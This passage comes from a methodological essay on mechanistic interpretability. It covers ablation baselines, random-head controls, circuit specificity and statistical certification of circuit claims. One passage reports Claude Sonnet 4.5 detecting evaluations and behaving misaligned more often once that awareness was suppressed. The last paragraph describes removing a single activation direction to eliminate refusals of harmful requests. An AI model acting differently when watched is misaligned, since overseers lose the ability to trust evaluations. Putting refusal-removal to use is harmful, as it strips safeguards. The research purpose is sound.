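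The result also depends on how strongly we read ordinary phrases. "The circuit" may mean the only circuit, or just the one the paper found. If we don't count the 12 claims that exceeded their evidence only because of how such phrases were read, the share falls to 47.0%. The ratings also ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The rules for raters put "encodes" on the third rung, but a checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors puts it on the first. Under the checklist, a researcher who trains a classifier on activations and reports that the model "encodes" a concept has not overstated anything.

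The survey selects papers to cover the main types of method, not as a random sample, and cautions that its results don't show that the papers' findings are unreliable. It also doesn't measure how often papers leave out the reference. Its scheme would count the claim "ablating this head lowers accuracy" as fully matching its evidence, even if the paper never stated what replaced the head's activation.

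### The pragmatic view

Some researchers prefer to judge interpretability by what it allows people to do. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now measure progress with proxy tasks, which have a clear result that should indicate progress towards making advanced AI safe. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researcher that this goal had come closer.

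One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in the existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The team learned something useful about how the model detects tests without needing a full account of it.

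Nanda and colleagues also think they wasted time by not working this way. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured how accurately these reconstructed activations with few active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't tell what the improvement meant. They learned more when they tested whether classifiers built on these features generalised better to unfamiliar data, and found that the classifiers mostly did not.

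On this view, a disagreement about baselines matters only if it affects a task. This is a reasonable way to choose a reference, since a task often makes one alternative obvious. If an engineer wants to remove 20 heads to make a model faster, the relevant comparison is with a model that lacks those heads, and the best ranking is the one that preserves the most performance after they are removed.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. Several explanations may account for the success, and the evidence has to rule out those that predict failure elsewhere. They think the classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features failed on new data because the training data did not determine which features should generalise, and that a theory of what the evidence can determine would have made the failure predictable.

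The reply is right about the risk, but Nanda and colleagues already require the proxy to be informative about the real goal, and they discovered the classifiers' failure by running the test. Joshi and colleagues explained the failure afterwards, and they acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their framework can predict failures.

The pragmatic view also needs a reference. The 8% figure is informative because the unaltered model scored 0% on the same tests, and subtracting more or less of the direction might have given a different figure. A pragmatist can stop asking what share of a behaviour belongs to each component, but still has to report the intervention and what the result was compared with.

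### The form of a complete claim

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers define the quantity they report before they estimate it, as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In the notation of the earlier sections, the estimand for a component's effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\ v \sim R(x)}\left[M(f_\theta(x)) - M\left(f_\theta(x_{[S \leftarrow v]})\right)\right]$$

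where $\theta$ is the trained network's weights, $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $R(x)$ is the distribution of replacement values for $S$. With zero or mean ablation, $R(x)$ puts all its weight on one value. With a matched counterfactual, it depends on the prompt. The formula assumes that the other components are free to respond, so a researcher who freezes some of them has to say so.

For example, Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit by ablating everything outside it, so their result is, strictly speaking, an attribution to the heads that the circuit leaves out.

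| What to state | Wang and colleagues' test |
|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 small, with the weights that OpenAI released |
| Component | Every attention head outside the 26-head circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where it doesn't use them |
| Metric | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong name |
| Inputs | IOI prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects |
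| Replacement value | Each head's mean over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names |
| Other components | Left in place and free to respond |
| Averaging | Mean logit difference with the replacement compared with the mean without it |
| Result | A fall of 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10 |

"The circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance" is convenient shorthand for a reader who has seen these details. Without them, the reader can't tell why Miller and colleagues got different percentages for the same circuit.

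Some claims need more entries, such as the number of seeds for a claim about a training recipe. Claims from experiments that add noise or move an activation along a direction need the size of the change, which Erramilli includes in the definition of an effect.

A researcher who states the reference can still make a broad claim, by specifying a wider distribution of prompts or a larger population of networks and then collecting the evidence for it. This matters because a claim about only 15 sentence templates may be too narrow to be interesting, as researchers study GPT-2 small to learn about more than those templates. If no single replacement value seems right, the researcher can list several and report the result as a range. A researcher who has studied only one trained network can state that other seeds are untested.

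## Testing a conditional claim

Once a claim specifies the network, the inputs and the replacement value, an experiment can test it. Suppose ablating a task's circuit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. Before attributing this drop to the circuit, we need a control comparison that measures how much accuracy falls when we ablate other components instead. We also need to know whether a larger sample of prompts would give a similar result.

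### Random heads from the same layers

A common control is to ablate a random set of components of the same size and type, because removing more of a network usually does more damage and an MLP block does a different job from an attention head. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) also matches the layer, pairing each head in the circuit with another head from the same layer. Xu then ablates all the heads in those layers as an upper bound on the effect.

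The layer matters because in some layers, ablating even randomly chosen heads greatly reduces accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested the open language model OLMo 1B on sequences of five items, such as days or numbers. The model predicted the next item correctly 80.5% of the time. Earlier researchers had described "successor heads", which attend to the latest item in such a sequence and increment it. Xu therefore picked the five heads that attended most selectively from the last item to itself. Mean-ablating them reduced accuracy by 80.5 points, to zero. But mean-ablating five random heads from the same layer also reduced it by 40.7 points.

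All five successor heads were in the first layer, which every later layer depends on. The model has 16 layers of 16 heads, so five heads chosen at random from the whole network would rarely include more than one from the first layer. Ablating them as a control would probably have done much less damage and made the successor heads look more special than they are. First layers are not always this fragile, though. Xu studied a model with 51 million parameters that had learned to recall a code word, and found that ablating four first-layer heads cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four others in the same layer changed nothing.

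### Why one random draw can mislead

The figure of 40.7 comes from a single random set of heads. Xu later drew ten sets for each experiment. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Chosen heads | Loss from chosen heads | Loss from one random set | Loss from ten random sets (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor heads, OLMo 1B | 80.5 | 40.7 | 57.5 ± 18.1 |
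| Successor heads, Pythia 1B | 38.1 | 3.4 | 21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name in IOI, OLMo 1B | 32 | −5 (a gain) | 6.6 ± 9.3 |
| Name movers in IOI, OLMoE 1B-7B | 18 | 0.6 | 0.5 ± 5.1 |

In Pythia 1B, the successor heads did 11 times as much damage as the first random set, but only 1.8 times as much as the average of ten random sets. The results for those ten sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, so at least one random set did nearly twice as much damage as the successor heads. If the successor heads were no different from random ones, each of the 11 sets would be equally likely to do the most damage. The successor heads ranked second at best, so the $p$-value is at least 2/11, or about 0.18.

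Xu attributes the wide spread to the importance of the first layer. This explanation makes sense for OLMo 1B, but the five heads in Pythia 1B are in later layers. Some random sets there may have included heads that attend to the previous token. But ablating Pythia's whole previous-token circuit reduced performance on this task by 28 points, so including such heads would not obviously explain a 73-point loss on its own.

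Ratios can also exaggerate an effect. The name movers in OLMoE, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, did 34 times as much damage as the random sets. If the random sets had done 1 point of damage on average instead of 0.5, the ratio would have been 18. The name movers' effect was about 3.4 standard deviations above the random average, which is more informative than the ratio.

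In OLMo 1B's first layer, only 11 heads remain after excluding the successor heads. They form 462 possible sets of five, so a researcher could test all of these sets instead of sampling.

### Controls that remove the information

Ablating random heads shows how much damage any ablation of that size would do, but testing a claim about particular information requires a control that lacks that information.

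Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence stating that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers, to test whether the explanations made use of the expert's opinion. In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in activation space that predicted the named option with an $R^2$ of 0.95. On all three seeds, intervening along this direction changed the explanation pass more than intervening along a random direction with similar geometry.

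A stricter control weakens this evidence. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels recording which option the expert had named, then fitted a new direction with the same procedure. The new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on finding the direction for the right option. The rest may have, but Eftekharizadeh does not consider the claim established.

A randomly initialised network is a control for the method. It has the same architecture as the trained network but has learned nothing, so a circuit that the method finds in it can't be a learned mechanism. Conmy and colleagues ran a similar control when they shuffled a trained network's weights and still saw lower loss with zero ablation. A shuffled network is closer to the trained one in one respect, because shuffling preserves the sizes of the trained weights.

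Untrained networks can score highly on measures that seem to indicate learning. To look for specialised computation, Xu measures roughly how many independent directions a head's output varies in across prompts. In Pythia models, first-layer heads start at about 60 and fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. A trained head with a score of 20 might seem to have learned something complex, but its score was higher before training. Xu therefore adds up each head's scores over all of training, which favours heads that gain a high score and keep it.

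Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't show that a circuit is specific to one task, because the untrained network also lacks the general machinery that the trained network uses for every task.

### Using circuits for other tasks as controls

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) test whether circuits are specific by comparing each task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and six tasks:

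- adding two-digit numbers
- evaluating Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)"
- IOI
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- answering science questions from ARC Easy
- answering harder science questions from ARC Challenge.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every attention head and MLP block with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. EAP-IG scores components against a counterfactual prompt, so the search and the test use different baselines. They repeated the test with mean ablation to check whether this difference mattered.

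Their measure of necessity compares the circuit $S$ with a random control set $C$ from outside it:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(C) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

where each accuracy is the one that remains after ablating the set in brackets, and $\varnothing$ means that nothing is ablated. If a model scores 80% normally, 70% after ablating the control and 10% after ablating the circuit, the necessity is $(0.7 - 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75$. The control is supposed to have the same size and mix of component types as the circuit, though not necessarily the same layers.

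To test whether a circuit is specific to its task, they subtract the average damage from the other five tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B.$$

A gap near zero means ablating another task's circuit damages task $A$ about as much as ablating task $A$'s own circuit. Both tests were also run on circuits made of individual MLP neurons, and everything was repeated with RelP, a method that multiplies the same activation differences by a modified gradient.

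| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap with zeros | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap with means | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

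The same heads and MLP blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but under EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit lowers performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. Neuron circuits vary greatly between prompts of the same task, yet ablating a task's own neuron circuit lowers performance much more than ablating another task's. Both ablation methods give this result.

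The control has a weakness that is not visible in the averages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, so a control drawn from outside the circuit cannot include any MLP blocks to match them. Some of the measured necessity may therefore come from the general importance of MLP blocks.

Large circuits also limit what the specificity gap can show. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 blocks share at least 22. Ablating either set would probably make the model fail at most tasks. The gap for RelP's circuits averaged about 13 points in the two Gemma models, but at most 1.1 in the other three. The circuits in those three models also had low necessity (0.07 to 0.21), meaning that ablating them was not much worse than ablating random components.

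For pairs of tasks, Li and Subramani also separately ablated the components shared by both circuits and those found in only one. They used stricter circuits here, containing only the components that appeared for every prompt. Ablating the shared components usually did the most damage. Addition was an exception, because ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95% of its accuracy but only 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text whatever the prompt.

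The choice of method can change the circuit more than the choice of task does. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, but the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23.

In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neuron circuits but had a tenth as many units. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%. But ablating each prompt's own most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, a more than 160,000-fold drop in probability. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. A circuit that keeps only recurring components can therefore leave out the mechanism that researchers want to explain.

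### Confidence sequences

A control comparison still relies on a limited sample of prompts. According to Li and Subramani, Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed hypothesis tests for whether a circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. Tests of a given circuit use a fixed ablation and distribution of prompts, so they can't test either choice.

Ordinary tests and confidence intervals also assume that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. In practice, researchers often look at the results while an experiment is running and stop when they seem clear, which makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests a growing sample ten times at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive rises to nearly 20%.

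Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, addresses this problem. It requires a score between 0 and 1 for every intervention, such as the share of the original behaviour that a patch restores. For a sample size $n$ chosen in advance and an error probability $\delta$, the true mean lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the sample mean with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 interventions.

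A confidence sequence gives an interval after every intervention, and the probability that all of them contain the true mean is at least $1 - \delta$. A researcher can therefore stop at any time. The simplest version divides the error probability among the looks by replacing $\delta$ in the formula with

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These amounts add up to $\delta$ over all $n$. Being able to stop at any time widens the margin after 738 interventions from 0.05 to 0.109, and reaching 0.05 now takes about 4,200 interventions.

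Asiaee uses a method based on betting, which reduced the number of interventions by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. For each possible mean $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true mean is different. After a score of $B_t$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m)$, where $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen before seeing the score. If the true mean is $m$, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. We can therefore rule out $m$ once the money reaches $1/\delta$. For example, with $m = 0.5$, a constant stake of 0.5 and scores that are all 1, the money grows by a quarter each time and passes 20 after 14 interventions, which rules out 0.5 at $\delta = 0.05$.

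A researcher may also want to oversample interventions that seem likely to expose failures. Suppose one type makes up 10% of the intended interventions and fails half the time, while the others never fail, so the true failure rate is 5%. If the researcher makes this type half of the sample, the observed rate will be about 25%. To bring the estimate back to 5%, the researcher can weight each result by its type's intended frequency divided by its sampling frequency, which is $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$ for the risky type.

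The framework takes the distributions of inputs and interventions as given. In one of Asiaee's examples, an intervention swaps each part of an internal state with a certain probability, and changing that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 changes the claim. We can use a confidence sequence to test either version of the claim validly, but not to choose which version to test.

It also takes the score as given. Asiaee's score for patching counts any recovery above 100% as 100%. If a patch restored 150% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest, the plain average would be 100%, but this score would average 75%. The cap prevents a few prompts from producing enormous percentages, as they did in Miller and colleagues' tests, but it also hides overshooting.

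We could use the same method to compare the circuit with random controls. For each prompt, we would ablate the circuit and a new random control set, then record 1 if only the circuit's ablation caused an error, 0 if only the control's did, and 0.5 otherwise. A mean reliably above 0.5 would show that the circuit does more damage than the average control. It would not show that the circuit does more damage than nearly all controls, which was the harder question in Pythia 1B.

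### Guarantees about the prompts

A confidence sequence evaluates a circuit we already have, whereas Anani and colleagues ask whether a different dataset would have produced a different circuit. They repeatedly find a circuit after deleting random prompts from the dataset, and keep the components that appear in nearly all of these circuits. They also certify that components which almost never appear are outside the circuit, and abstain on the rest.

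In an image classifier, the certified circuit for "African crocodile" kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. Leaving out unstable components also made circuits smaller. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits needed up to 80% fewer connections for the same or better accuracy.

The method takes the original dataset and the search algorithm as given. The bird was presumably easy to remove because it appeared in only some of the photographs. If every IOI prompt used the same template, a component that responded only to the template would still appear in nearly every run and pass the method's test. If the search always made the same mistake, its result would also be stable. Stability is therefore evidence that a circuit does not depend on a few particular prompts, but showing that the circuit matters requires a control comparison.

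### What a finite experiment can certify

He and colleagues ask which claims about a network's mechanism an experiment can establish at all, and how many interventions that takes. Their answer depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the actual network from the most similar network for which the claim is false. They measure this with

$$D^* = \max_w \inf_{\theta'} \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\right).$$

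Here $\theta$ is the actual mechanism, $\theta'$ ranges over mechanisms that make the claim false, $P^a$ is the distribution of results from intervention $a$, and $w_a$ is the share of trials that use $a$. $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials among interventions as well as possible.

If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. In an example from He and colleagues, two small networks produce the same outputs at a certain delay but work differently inside, so inputs and outputs at that delay can never be used to distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well would give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The same reasoning applies to the choice of replacement value. If two networks respond identically whenever we swap activations between prompts, but differently to mean ablation, swaps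 alone can't settle a claim about mean ablation.

If $D^*$ is positive, any procedure that is sure to confirm the true claim eventually, and confirms false claims with probability at most $\alpha$, needs an average of at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. He and colleagues apply this to claims about circuit size, such as "some set of at most three heads succeeds on more than 90% of prompt pairs". For a set with success rate $\mu$ and a threshold $\tau$,

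$$D^* = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

In the results described earlier, the best three heads in GPT-2 small succeeded on 90.5% of pairs, so certifying this claim with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.9$ takes at least about 21,000 interventions. In the model with seed 81, the best two heads succeeded on 97.5% of pairs, so about 70 interventions could be enough to certify the claim for them. The minimum number of interventions is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the circuit's success rate and the threshold $\tau$. The procedure that He and colleagues used needed 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

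To show that some set is sufficient, we only need one that works, so the procedure averages the evidence over all the candidate sets. Suppose there are 100 candidates, one with evidence of 10,000 to 1 in its favour and 99 with evidence of 0.5 to 1. The average is about 100, well above the 20 needed for $\alpha = 0.05$. Multiplying the evidence would give a number close to zero because of the other 99 candidates.

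Researchers more often estimate each set's success rate and check whether any is above the threshold. He et al. tested this practice on claims that were false by half a percentage point. The practice accepted these claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their own procedure accepted none in 3,600 audits of such claims.

They then audited seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters on IOI, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets and the expected number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,000 interventions each. The actual number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims.

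The success rate of almost 99% does not mean that 99% of circuit claims are true, because He and colleagues registered a claim only if a set had passed the threshold in a pilot, and ran an audit only if they expected it to fit their budget. However, chance can't explain the result, because they would have expected to certify at most about 11 of the 223 claims if all had been false. Every certified set also passed the threshold on a new sample of prompts.

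They also certified all 118 claims that no smaller set would work. These claims take more interventions to certify because every smaller set has to be shown to fail. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

The audits take as given the weights, the prompt pairs, the replacement values, the token position and the threshold. The replacement values came from the other prompt in each pair, and the researchers swapped heads only at the last token. A certified circuit of two heads is therefore the smallest set that transfers the answer under those conditions. Mean ablation, or swapping heads at another position, could give a circuit of a different size without contradicting the certificate.

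He and colleagues also certified a claim about refusal in five models. Removing a single direction from the residual stream reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. They counted an answer as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contained a refusal phrase, so removing a direction would also pass the test if it made the model write nonsense. Adding a certified direction is a useful check, because nonsense would rarely contain a refusal phrase. It made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.
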